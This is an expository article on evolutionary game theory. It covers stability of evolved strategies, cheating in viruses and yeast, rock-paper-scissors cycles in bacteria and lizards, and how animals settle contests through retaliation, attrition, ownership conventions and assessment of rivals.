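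Suppose instead that the animals are fixed types, and that a group of newcomers arrives with types 1 and 2 in the ratio 18:17. As a group they also do better than the residents, but the two types don't share the gain. Against this group type 2 earns 3.06 and type 1 earns 1.51, so type 2 multiplies and the group loses the ratio that gave it its advantage. The population then spirals back to its original proportions. To keep the group's advantage, the type 2 newcomers would have to transfer some of their reproductive success to type 1. A randomising mutant avoids this problem because the same animal performs both acts.

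So the converse of the theorem fails, and a population can settle at a mixture that is not an ESS. Taylor and Jonker concluded that an ESS is safe even against subgroups that act together, which stability among selfish types does not require. They also showed that if strategy 2 earns slightly more than 3 against itself, instead of 1, the population spirals away from its equilibrium and ends in a permanent cycle around it.

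The theorem also depends on births and deaths happening continuously. If one generation replaces another all at once, the population can overshoot. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with a small penalty for both players in each draw, the even mixture is an ESS, and in continuous time the population spirals in towards it. Taylor and Jonker found that with separate generations a small penalty isn't enough to bring the population to the even mixture, because each generation's step carries it past the curve it would follow in continuous time.

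When draws cost nothing, the game has no ESS, and a note co-authored by Hofbauer showed that the shares of the three types then cycle forever in closed loops. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) extends this to zero-sum games in general, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. There the replicator equation reduces to a set of linked oscillators, like pendulums without friction. Such games rarely have an ESS because every strategy earns 0 against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game. If a mutant ties with the resident, the resident earns 0 against the mutant, which is no more than the mutant earns against itself, so the second condition fails. Only a strategy that beats every other one can therefore be an ESS. *An adaptive dynamics framework for microbial ecology and evolution* (2025) uses this argument to show that its model of competing teams of microbes has no ESS and never stops evolving.

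### Strategies that selection leads away from

Many traits vary by degrees, such as how much effort an animal puts into a shared task. Leimar and McNamara require that no mutant can invade an evolutionary endpoint in such traits, and that selection returns the population to it after a small displacement. Biologists call the second property convergence stability, and a strategy can lack it even if no mutant can invade.

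Selection can move a population away from an ESS, even though no mutant can invade a population already there. Suppose that animals work in pairs, and that one that puts in effort *x* while its partner puts in *y* gains 3*xy* − *x*². If nobody makes any effort, a mutant that makes some loses *x*² and gets no benefit, so zero effort is an ESS. But if everyone puts in 0.1, the best effort is 0.15, which gains 0.0225 against the residents' 0.02. The best effort is always one and a half times what the others put in, so effort in any population above zero rises until it reaches the most the animals can manage.

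The test for convergence stability uses the selection gradient, the rate at which a mutant's payoff changes as its trait rises slightly above the residents'. The gradient must be positive below a convergence-stable point and negative above it. Here the gradient at effort *x* is 3*x* − 2*x*, or *x*, which is positive everywhere above zero, so zero fails the test. If the trait is the probability of playing Hawk, *p*, the gradient in the example above is 2 − 5*p*, which changes from positive to negative at 0.4. Day and Taylor, in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, show that the usual ESS conditions for games with distinct acts are a special case of the conditions for continuous traits.

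Conversely, selection can draw a population towards a strategy that mutants on both sides of it can invade, and the population then splits into two types.

### Small populations

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. In a population of *N* animals, chance alone will eventually leave only the descendants of one of them. If a mutation has no effect on fitness, its bearer has a 1/*N* chance of being that ancestor. So a natural test of whether selection helps a mutant replace the residents is whether its chance of doing so exceeds 1/*N*.

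Martin Nowak and colleagues applied the test in 2004 to games in which each of two strategies resists the other once it is common. By the usual definition both are ESSs, so a lone mutant should die out. They found that when selection is weak and the population fairly large, a lone mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1/*N* if its strategy starts to do better than the residents' before its share reaches one third. To take over, the mutant's descendants must increase from one animal to *N*. The advantage or disadvantage when there are *i* mutants counts in proportion to *N* − *i*, the number of residents left, so payoffs matter most early on. The mutants' average share, weighted in this way, is one third.

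In the last section's matching game, A players earn 2 with each other and B players earn 1. The invasion barrier is exactly one third, so selection neither helps nor hinders a lone A player's takeover. If two A players earned 3 instead, the barrier would be a quarter, and in a population of 100 the A player's chance of taking over would be slightly better than 1 in 100. That chance is small, but mutations recur, so the population would not stay all B permanently. Nowak and colleagues used the rule to show how a few individuals who return help could replace a population of defectors.

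The stable strategy can also be different in a small population. Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1988 that an animal in a small population can gain by harming its rivals, because selection compares its offspring with theirs. In a population of ten Hawk–Dove players, each resident has one ninth of its contests against a lone mutant, while the mutant never meets itself. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, Hawk and Dove both earn 1.2 against residents that play Hawk 40 per cent of the time, so a mutant that plays Hawk more often loses nothing but lowers the residents' average payoff. In a population of *N* players, the frequency of Hawk play that gives no mutant an advantage is 0.4*N*/(*N* − 2), which is 50 per cent for ten players and 41 per cent for a hundred.

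### Genes and the streetcar

Taylor and Jonker's assumption that offspring copy their parent's strategy fails when the fittest type does not reliably produce offspring of its own type. The standard example is the gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease. In regions with malaria, people who carry one copy survive better than people with none, and people with two copies fall seriously ill. If every parent carried one copy, only half of their children would. Selection therefore can't fill the population with carriers, even though they are the fittest type. Critics of evolutionary game theory used cases like this to argue that working out the best strategy does little to predict what will evolve.

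The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein answered them in 1996 by comparing evolution to a streetcar. The car stops when the genes present allow no further change, but it may start again when a new passenger, a mutation, gets on. It continues from stop to stop until it reaches a terminus that no mutation can move it from. Extending work by Eshel and Feldman, Hammerstein showed for a broad class of genetic models that the population's average strategy at the terminus is a Nash equilibrium. In the sickle-cell case, a mutation that put both versions of the gene on one chromosome would let carriers breed true. A similar mutation has occurred in the mosquito *Culex pipiens*, some of which carry an insecticide-resistant and an ordinary version of the same gene side by side on one chromosome.

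Hammerstein's answer concerns the long run. A population may take a long time to reach a stable strategy, because the right mutation has to arise and the game has to stay the same until it does. Microbes present less of a problem, since bacteria and budding yeast cells mostly copy themselves. They also breed fast enough for biologists to watch strategies spread, and they play these games without rational calculation.

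### Viruses that cheat

Φ6 is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. When several phages enter the same cell, each makes proteins that the others can use. A phage that makes fewer proteins and takes a larger share of the supply would gain at the others' expense.

*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Paul Turner and Lin Chao set out to test whether exchanging genes inside shared cells speeds up adaptation, rather than to study cheating. They kept three populations for 250 generations with five phages for every bacterium, so that most cells took in several, and three with one phage for every 500 bacteria. Phages from the uncrowded populations improved both in shared cells and when each had a cell to itself. Those from the crowded populations improved only in shared cells and did poorly alone.

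In 1999 Turner and Chao worked out the payoffs for ΦH2, a phage that had evolved in crowded conditions. They mixed it with its ancestor at five starting frequencies, from 10 to 90 per cent, and measured how the ratio between the two changed after one round of infection at five phages per cell. ΦH2 had 1.99 times the ancestor's fitness when it was rare, and so met mostly ancestors, and 1.28 times when it was common. They then let each phage enter cells separately before mixing them, and ΦH2 on its own had 0.83 of the ancestor's fitness. Dividing 0.83 by 1.28 gave the last payoff, 0.65 for an ancestor surrounded by ΦH2.

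| | With ancestors | With ΦH2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor** | 1 | 0.65 |
| **ΦH2** | 1.99 | 0.83 |

ΦH2 does better than the ancestor whichever of the two it shares a cell with, so it spreads until the ancestor is gone, and the population ends up 17 per cent less fit. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the ancestor is the cooperator. It did not happen in the uncrowded populations because almost every phage there shared its cell only with its own copies.

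The pairwise table simplifies what happens in a cell with five phages. Turner and Chao had to extrapolate their measurements to frequencies of 0 and 100 per cent. *Collective action in an RNA virus* replaces the pairs in their analysis with a model of a group sharing a common product. It is also unclear how ΦH2 cheats. Singhal and colleagues confirm that it produces fewer offspring per cell when alone. Turner and Chao suggested that in mixed cells its genome may end up in more than its share of the new virus shells, but nobody has confirmed this.

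The payoffs themselves can evolve. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao bred the ancestor in conditions where every phage had a cell to itself, then competed the resulting cooperators against selfish phages. This time the payoffs implied that the two would coexist, so ΦH2's victory had depended on which cooperator it met. Coexistence can also result when cheats lose the ability to reproduce by themselves. Some viral particles have lost most of their genes and can reproduce only in a cell that also contains a complete virus, so they can never replace the viruses they exploit.

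### Yeast that share sugar

Coexistence of this kind corresponds to a different game, which *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates with two people in a car stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth *b* to each of them, and clearing the road costs *c*, which they split if both shovel. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, the payoffs are:

| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
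|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | 3 | 2 |
| **Stay in the car** | 4 | 0 |

A player does better by staying in the car if the partner shovels, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but by shovelling if the partner stays. If a fraction *x* of a population shovels, shovelling earns 2 + *x* and staying earns 4*x*, which are equal when two thirds shovel. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the Hawk–Dove game, with staying in the car as Hawk. Cooperators survive because each gains enough from its own work to make working worthwhile when few others do it.

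Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden found a snowdrift game in baker's yeast in 2009. Yeast prefers simple sugars, and can obtain them by making invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar outside the cell. Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak explain in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* that a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar its enzyme releases, and the rest drifts to its neighbours. Making the enzyme also uses energy. Gore's team built a cheat strain without the gene for invertase and grew it with the enzyme-making strain in well-mixed cultures on table sugar. In most conditions neither strain drove out the other, because whichever was rarer grew faster.

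Producers can persist on a 1 per cent return because growth rises steeply with the first traces of sugar and then levels off. If growth were proportional to the sugar supply raised to the power 0.15, for example, 1 per cent of the sugar would support half the maximum growth. A rare producer among starving cheats gains a great deal from its small private share. Where producers are common, sugar is plentiful, so the same 1 per cent adds almost nothing, and cheats do better because they avoid the burden of production.

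*Games microbes play*, a later summary by Gore's group, reports that ordinary yeast adjusts to this game without anyone adding or removing cheats. Its cells stop making invertase when glucose is abundant, so in effect they cooperate only when cheats are present. The group also found that growing the cells in fixed positions, so that they kept the same neighbours, always helped the producers, although some theorists had predicted that it could harm them in a snowdrift game.

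Later experiments showed that cheats can help a population as well as burden it. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixed population could produce more yeast than producers alone, partly because cells waste sugar when they have a lot of it. Alvaro Sanchez and Gore, however, showed that mixtures are fragile. Depending on the starting mix, their cultures either settled into coexistence or collapsed, because too few producers cannot release enough sugar for a sparse population to grow. Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment* reports that when Sanchez and Gore suddenly diluted stable cultures, all the producer-only populations survived, but only one of the six mixed populations did. The share of each type in a mixture can thus look stable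 even though the population has become less able to survive a shock.

It is uncertain whether wild yeast plays this game. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, put cheats at about a tenth of strains. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, tested 110 strains from natural habitats and found that every one made invertase. The only variants were three strains from sugary nectar, which had extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme. Bozdag and Greig suggest that such differences may reflect adaptation to the local sugar supply rather than a contest between producers and cheats.

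Cells also don't have to choose between full production and none. In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki and Okada (2015) used a mathematical model in which contributions vary by degrees, and cooperators and cheats often merged into a single type. The stable mixture in the yeast flask may therefore be partly a result of the experimenters using only two strains.

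### Bacteria and lizards that go round in circles

When a population has three types and each can displace one of the others, a cooperative type may persist without settling at a fixed share. Benjamin Kerr, Margaret Riley, Marcus Feldman and Brendan Bohannan set up such a game in 2002 with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces colicin, a toxin that kills cells of the ordinary, sensitive strain. Producer cells that release the toxin burst and die, which benefits the rest of their strain. The third strain resists the toxin, but the change that protects it also makes it worse at absorbing nutrients. Producers kill sensitive cells, resistant cells outgrow producers because they don't make the toxin, and sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones.

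Kerr's team grew the three strains together in shaken flasks and on the surface of plates, moving a sample to fresh medium each day. In the flasks, the producers soon wiped out the sensitive cells, and resistant cells then displaced the producers, leaving only resistant cells. On plates where the transfer preserved each cell's position relative to its neighbours, all three strains survived to the end of the experiment. Patches of each strain spread into patches of the strain it could beat and lost ground to the strain that could beat it. When the team scrambled the positions at every transfer, the sensitive cells and then the producers died out, as they had in the flasks. A cycle can continue only if each type survives when it is rare, and the sensitive cells in a well-mixed flask could not escape the producers.

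Benjamin Kirkup and Riley reported in 2004 that colicin-producing strains play the same game inside mice. In 2020 a team that included Chao engineered three *E. coli* strains with different toxins and found that the weakest one tended to take over the plate. This happens because strain B remains common if strain A is bad at killing it, and B then keeps down C, the strain that kills A.

The best-known example in animals is the side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, which Barry Sinervo studied in the hills of central California. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are large and aggressive, and they hold big territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates, and The Scientist's *Sly Guys* describes them as the cooperative type. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak matings. According to UC Santa Cruz (2010), orange males can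 take territory from blue males, but they can't watch all their females, so yellow males mate with some of them. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away.

In 1996 Sinervo and Curtis Lively estimated from field data how many mates each type could expect against each of the others. Each type could invade one of the others when it was rare, and could be invaded by the remaining one. Their model predicted that the frequencies would oscillate, and over six years in the field they did, with orange males following blue, then yellow, and eventually blue again. But six years is only about one cycle, and the payoffs came from the same population whose history they were meant to explain. Paternity tests by Kelly Zamudio and Sinervo provided further support. Wells, in *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard*, describes them as showing how the three strategies can coexist. Yellow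 males fathered young after their own deaths, from sperm that females had stored.

Sinervo and others had supposed that three variants of one gene produced the three colours, which would match the lizards well to the replicator equation's three inherited types. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found two variants, one of which can produce different kinds of male depending on circumstances. The lizards still play rock–paper–scissors, but a yellow or blue throat may partly reflect the conditions in which a lizard grew up, so a model of the cycle has to include that response as well as the inherited types.

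The lizard game can also end, and some populations of side-blotched lizards have lost one or two of their three types. European wall lizards had their own three-colour system, which had persisted for about a million years. Uller et al. (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, found that the three colours are disappearing where a new type of male has spread. These males have a strong mating advantage over the older types.

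## Restrained fighting and respect for ownership

Maynard Smith and Price built their 1973 model for animals that have the weapons to kill one another but seldom use them. They wanted to know whether selection between individuals could, even in theory, keep such fights harmless. They tested this with a computer simulation and added a short argument about contests in which neither animal can hurt the other.

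### The 1973 simulation

In the simulation, two animals of equal strength take turns. On each turn an animal fights harmlessly, makes a dangerous attack or retreats, and a retreat ends the contest. Each dangerous attack has a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. An animal gains 60 points for winning and loses 100 for a serious injury. If a dangerous attack causes no serious injury, its target loses 2 points for a scratch. Animals that avoid serious injury also gain up to 20 points for the time and energy they save in a short contest.

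The five strategies are:

- **Mouse** fights harmlessly and retreats as soon as its opponent makes a dangerous attack.
- **Hawk** always attacks dangerously, until it is seriously injured or its opponent retreats.
- **Bully** attacks dangerously if it moves first or if its opponent fights harmlessly. It stops attacking when its opponent hits back, and retreats if that happens again.
- **Retaliator** fights harmlessly, but answers every dangerous attack with one of its own.
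- **Prober-Retaliator** behaves like Retaliator, except that it makes an unprovoked attack 5 per cent of the time. It returns to harmless fighting if its opponent hits back and keeps attacking if its opponent does not.

When neither animal attacks dangerously, the contest runs for a set number of moves before one gives up. The computer simulated 2,000 contests of each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

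| | Against Hawk | Against Mouse | Against Bully | Against Retaliator | Against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Each column shows how the five strategies would do in a population made up almost entirely of one of them. Among Hawks, a Hawk earns −19.5, because every fight ends with one animal seriously injured. A Mouse earns 19.5 there by leaving at once, and a Bully earns 4.9, so both can invade. Hawks and Bullies earn 80 among Mice, while Mice earn 29. Hawks, Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators all do better among Bullies than Bullies do. Retaliators do slightly better than Prober-Retaliators in a population of Prober-Retaliators,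 23.1 to 21.9. The Retaliator column is the only one in which no other strategy beats the resident.

A Hawk scores −18.1 against Retaliators because they fight back, but this result depends on how dangerous the attacks are. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if each attack had a 0.90 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, the animal that struck first would usually win, and Hawk would be an ESS.

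### Is Retaliator stable?

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, but Mice and Retaliators all earn 29.0 against each other and among themselves, so Retaliator fails the second condition of the definition on the next page of their paper. Suppose a fraction *m* of a population of Retaliators consists of Mice. Using the payoffs in the table, Retaliators earn 29 whichever type they meet, while a Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7*m* + 26.9(1 − *m*), which exceeds 29 once *m* passes 0.07. Prober-Retaliators then spread, because they take prizes from Mice that Retaliators would have to share. But Mice earn only 17.2 against Prober-Retaliators, who earn 21.9 against each other, so the number of Mice falls. Once Mice make up less than about 4 per cent of the population, Retaliators do better than Prober-Retaliators again.

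*Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) applied the replicator equation to a simplified version of the game and reached a similar conclusion. Selection favours Retaliators, but chance can raise the number of Mice until other strategies invade, and the population may then go through a whole cycle before Retaliators return. When the prize is worth less than the time spent contesting it, however, the population settles at a stable mixture of Bullies and Retaliators.

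J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves raised a different problem in *Nature* in 1975. They pointed out that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable, according to *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). The 1973 table confirms this. When 58 per cent of the population are Hawks and the rest are Bullies, both earn 20.4. A Mouse would earn 19.5 in that population, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. A third of the contests in this population are between two Hawks and end only when one is seriously injured.

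Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the point and said it should surprise nobody. Just as ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos have evolved different ways of moving fast over open plains, species with the same weapons may evolve different ways of fighting, depending on how their ancestors behaved. They still counted retaliation as one of the two stable outcomes and did not discuss its tie with Mouse.

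The stability of the Hawk–Bully mixture depends on small details of the payoffs. In the 1973 simulation, Retaliators do slightly worse than Hawks against Hawks because they start harmlessly and may take the first blow. Schuster and colleagues ignored that difference, and Retaliators can invade the mixture in their version. The simulation therefore shows that selection between individuals can keep fights restrained, not that it always does.

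### The war of attrition

When two Retaliators meet, they still have to settle which one gets the prize. Maynard Smith and Price considered contests in which the animals can only display and the one that displays longer wins. Maynard Smith gave the full derivation in 1974, and the model became known as the war of attrition.

Suppose the prize adds *v* to an animal's fitness and every minute of the contest reduces both animals' fitness by the same amount. A strategy is the fitness loss *m* at which an animal gives up. The more persistent animal gains *v* but loses only as much fitness as its opponent, because the contest ends when the opponent leaves.

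No fixed value of *m* is stable. Suppose the prize is worth 10. If every animal gives up at a cost of 3, each wins half its contests and earns 5 − 3 = 2 on average. A mutant that holds out until its cost reaches 3.1 wins every contest and earns 10 − 3 = 7, so persistence rises. But if every animal gives up at a cost of 8, the average payoff is 5 − 8 = −3, and a mutant that leaves at once does better by earning 0.

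A stable population must therefore vary in its persistence, and every degree of persistence must earn the same. Compare an animal that leaves at cost *m* with one that stays until *m* + *d*, where *d* is small. If the opponent is still there at *m*, staying costs up to *d* more and wins *v* if the opponent leaves in the meantime. The gain and the cost balance when the chance of the opponent leaving is *d*/*v*. This holds at every *m*, so animals must leave at a constant rate, however long they have already stayed. The proportion still displaying at cost *x* is then e^(−*x*/*v*), and the distribution of giving-up points is

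*p*(*x*) = (1/*v*) e^(−*x*/*v*)

If the prize is worth 10, 37 per cent of animals would accept a loss of more than 10 to win it, and 14 per cent would accept a loss of more than 20.

An animal that leaves at once gains nothing, and all animals have the same expected gain, so that gain is zero. Each animal wins *v* half the time but loses *v*/2 on average by displaying, so the two animals' combined losses equal the value of the prize on average. Maynard Smith pointed out that a group would do best if its members displayed only for a very short random time.

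Every mutant does as well against the residents as they do against each other, so stability depends on the second condition of the ESS definition, which requires residents to do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. For a mutant that always gives up at *m*, the difference is 2*v*e^(−*m*/*v*) − 3*v*/2 + *m*. Its minimum is about 0.19*v*, when *m* is about 0.69*v*, so the difference is always positive and the distribution is an ESS.

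Maynard Smith predicted from the model that contests would vary greatly in length, and that an animal's display would not reveal how long it intends to continue, because a rival could use that information. He found support for both predictions in a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which fights varied a great deal in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

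The dung fly *Scatophaga stercoraria* provided a better test. Males wait at cow pats for females, which arrive most often when the dung is fresh. A male that stays at an old pat gains if the others have left, but if the others stay, he does better to look for a fresh one. The zoologist Geoff Parker found that the time males stayed followed the distribution in the formula. This alone proves little, since any animal that leaves at a constant rate will produce it. But Parker also found that males that left early had about the same mating success as males that left late, as the theory requires. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled that Parker had shown this before hearing of the theory. The flies are not playing quite the same game, however, because many males compete at once rather than in pairs.

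### Contests settled by a convention

The war of attrition is wasteful, and Maynard Smith remarked in 1974 that rational beings would agree to toss a coin instead, with the loser leaving immediately. Each would then earn *v*/2 on average instead of nothing. Animals can't make such an agreement, but he proved that selection can produce the same result if the two animals differ in some way that both can recognise. The difference, such as which animal arrived first, need not affect who would win a fight or how much the prize is worth to either of them.

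Suppose the prize is worth 10, and each resident holds out until it has lost 12 if it arrived first, but leaves at once if it arrived second. Each resident is first half the time, so residents earn 5 on average and never have a long contest. A mutant that ignores the order of arrival and always holds out until it has lost 4 wins 10 when it is first and loses 4 when it is second, for an average of 3. A mutant that holds out until it has lost 15 also wins 10 when it is first, but when it is second it loses 12 to win a prize worth 10, so its average is 4. The residents' rule is stable against both, and against any other strategy that ignores who came first, as long as owners are prepared to lose more than the prize is worth.

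This convention can also replace the war of attrition. Its first followers earn nothing against the residents, just as the residents do against each other. But two followers who meet earn 5 each on average, while a resident earns about 3 against a follower. The distribution that was stable when animals could not tell who came first therefore fails the second condition once they can.

The same happens in the Hawk–Dove game. The strategy biologists call Bourgeois plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. With a prize worth 4 and an injury worth −10, Bourgeois averages 2 against itself, while a pure Hawk averages 0.5 against it, a pure Dove 1, and the 40 per cent Hawk mixture 0.8. Animals that all play Bourgeois avoid the injuries of fighting without having to be generous or understand the convention.

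The opposite convention, in which intruders play Hawk and owners play Dove, also earns its followers 2 per contest and also resists Hawks, Doves and the mixture. When followers of the two conventions meet, both fight or both give way, depending on which of them is the owner, and each earns −0.5 on average. The convention that more than half the population follows will therefore drive out the other.

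Maynard Smith and Parker called the reverse convention paradoxical and doubted that it occurs in nature. Owners often have a little more to gain than intruders, for example because they have explored a territory or built a nest. In a population that ignores ownership and plays the war of attrition, a mutant that persists as owner then earns more than the residents, while one that persists as intruder earns less. The reverse convention would be stable once established, but selection would not establish it from that starting point.

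### Do animals respect ownership?

The ethologist Hans Kummer tested the idea on hamadryas baboons, whose males fight over females. He put a male and a female that did not know each other in an enclosure for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, it avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Later he reversed the two males' roles, using a different female, and again the first arrival kept her. Strength alone cannot explain this, since each male gave way in turn. Maynard Smith and Parker thought that the owner might still value the female slightly more because it had spent effort forming a bond.

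They also described an experiment by L. E. Gilbert on a Californian swallowtail butterfly. Males occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and strangers usually leave when the occupant challenges them. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, so both became used to owning it. When he released them together, they fought until both were damaged and one left.

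The best-known test was Nick Davies's 1978 study of the speckled wood butterfly. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Davies netted the owner of a patch, let another male take it over and then released the original owner. The new owner always won the brief contest that followed, even though he had only just arrived.

Later studies did not support this. Leimar and McNamara report that when another male moved into a patch while its owner was away, the owner typically won it back on returning. In another experiment in a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer in contests over it. If the males were only following a convention that the current occupant wins, the returning owner should have given way, and recent meetings with females should have made no difference.

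The patches are also worth fighting for. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) put a resident and a non-resident male in an enclosure with one patch of sunlight. Residents mated about twice as often, mainly because males usually spotted females flying through the light. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that winners and losers behaved differently even before they met, and that small artificial marks could change who won.

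The butterflies may not be fighting at all. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* describes how the two males circle and then chase each other, without any apparent physical attack, until one leaves. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* suggests that the length of a chase depends on how attractive the other male looks to his pursuer. In one experiment, males marked with a red spot won more contests than males marked with a green one, perhaps because rivals found the red spot unattractive and soon lost interest.

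Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are better fighters or have more to gain. Maynard Smith had argued in 1989 that such differences exist in some species but are usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest without them. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, reviewed the experiments and found them inconclusive, because many cannot distinguish an animal's motivation to fight from the result of the contest. An owner that always wins may be stronger than its rivals, or the rivals may not be trying.

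### Intruders with nothing to lose

Bourgeois is stable only if winning the prize adds less to an animal's fitness than an injury takes away. Maynard Smith and Parker treated both amounts as fixed, but Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that they depend on how the rest of the population behaves. If other animals respect ownership, a territory is worth more because its owner can expect to keep it. An injury also takes less from an intruder, because an animal without a territory may never breed unless it fights.

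If animals need a territory to breed, and territories last a long time and rarely become vacant, an intruder that respects ownership will leave almost no offspring. It would lose little even if fighting meant certain death, so it should attack, and respect for ownership breaks down. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It applies to any difference that puts some animals permanently on the losing side, such as adult size. It does not apply to a convention that favours older animals, because a young animal can wait until the convention favours it.

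Grafen thought ownership conventions were still possible in some disputes. Patches of sunlight move and disappear, so a butterfly without one now may have one in two hours. Male lions may settle disputes over a receptive female by ownership, because each dispute concerns only one of the many matings a male might have. But Grafen expected serious fights over long-term territories. Intruders might appear to respect ownership while really looking for an empty territory or a weak owner. An observer would then record many quick retreats and few serious fights, even though the fights decided who held the land.

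Grafen also questioned how much restraint the theory predicts. In the war of attrition, animals use up the value of the prize in contesting it, and in the Hawk–Dove game, fights between Hawks still reduce the average payoff. He wrote that whether this counts as restraint depends on what one expected.

Kokko and colleagues built a model in which the value of a territory and the danger of being without one depend on how the whole population behaves. If many intruders die in fights, for example, the survivors have fewer competitors for vacant territories, which makes waiting more attractive. They found that full respect for ownership is stable when fights are dangerous and owners often die of other causes, because vacancies then arise without a fight. Universal fighting is stable when animals without territories die young and seldom find a territory to contest. Respect can also be partial, with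 owners always defending and intruders sometimes challenging them.

In their model, the reverse convention is still stable whenever full respect is, but it is a less likely outcome. If every animal fights at first, selection usually leads the population to full or partial respect for owners, even when owners and intruders are equally strong. Kokko and colleagues therefore argued that biologists had been too quick to dismiss ownership as a pure convention.

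### Sizing up an opponent

Animals often differ in strength, and a weaker animal gains by learning that it is weaker before it is injured. Parker proposed in 1974 that pushing, roaring and other harmless stages of a fight evolved for this purpose, and that dangerous fights happen mainly when the animals are too evenly matched to tell who would win.

Maynard Smith and Parker illustrated the idea with two rams that butt heads in a series of rounds. The prize is worth 10, and losing the first five rounds reduces a ram's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. If the stronger ram wins every round, one round shows which is stronger, and the stable strategy is to leave after losing it. If the stronger ram wins each round with probability 0.7, a loss is weaker evidence, and the stable strategy is to stay until the third round and leave after losing it. If the rams are equally strong, a ram learns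 nothing about relative strength from losing a round, and in the stable population 28 per cent leave after losing the first round and 72 per cent stay until they lose the fourth.

When two funnel-web spiders dispute a web, they vibrate it, which reveals the difference in their weights, and the lighter one retreats. Maynard Smith described how gluing a small lead weight to a potential loser's back makes it the winner.

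Leimar and McNamara describe a later model in which animals estimate their relative strength from repeated, imperfect observations. It predicts that opponents start with displays that take little effort or risk but reveal little about strength, and that closely matched opponents move on to more demanding or dangerous displays that reveal more. Fights between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* broadly follow this pattern, as do those between red deer stags, which roar, then walk side by side and finally lock antlers.

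Duels between damselflies fit less well with the idea that each male compares its opponent's strength with its own. According to American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, James Marden found that the male with less fat, and so less strength, gave way in more than 90 per cent of them. But closely matched males did not fight for longer than unequal ones, though they should if they were making that comparison. The leaner male would also usually lose if each male simply stopped when its own energy ran low, without judging its rival.

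If animals retreat from large opponents, selection should favour looking large. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a mutant that looks larger than it is, but behaves according to its true size, can always invade a population that can't detect the bluff. Selection then favours animals that can detect it, which limits how much manes and crests can exaggerate an animal's size.

An animal can also benefit from looking reckless. In the 1973 table, the best reply to a Hawk is to leave at once, so an animal that others take for a Hawk can win without fighting. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that this explains the apparent fury of some threat displays, and that other animals should learn to call the bluff. They thought musth, a periodic state of aggression in male elephants, might be harder to fake. During musth, glands on the head release a dark fluid that runs down the face, and other elephants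 keep away.

### Fights to the death

Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death rather than assess each other and withdraw, even though they are probably relatives. At most one can inherit the colony, so a queen that retreats gains nothing by surviving. Male wasps that emerge inside the same fig also fight dangerously over the females there. A comparison across fig wasp species found more severe injuries in species where fewer females emerge in each fig, which makes competition for mates fiercer.

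Leimar and McNamara conclude from such cases that Maynard Smith and Price emphasized the wrong cause, and that most fights stay restrained because of the prospect of breeding later rather than the threat of retaliation. An animal with many chances to breed ahead of it loses a great deal if it is injured and little if it retreats, whereas an animal on its last chance has no reason to retreat, even from a stronger opponent that is sure to hit back.

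The 1973 paper already contained part of this answer. Maynard Smith and Price gave no penalty for retreating unhurt because they assumed the males would have other chances to mate. They found that Hawk would be the best strategy if retreating carried the same 100-point penalty as a serious injury. They thought this would fit a species in which each male fights once in its life and its reproduction depends entirely on the result. Retaliation makes attacking risky in their simulation, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the animal would lose by retreating.

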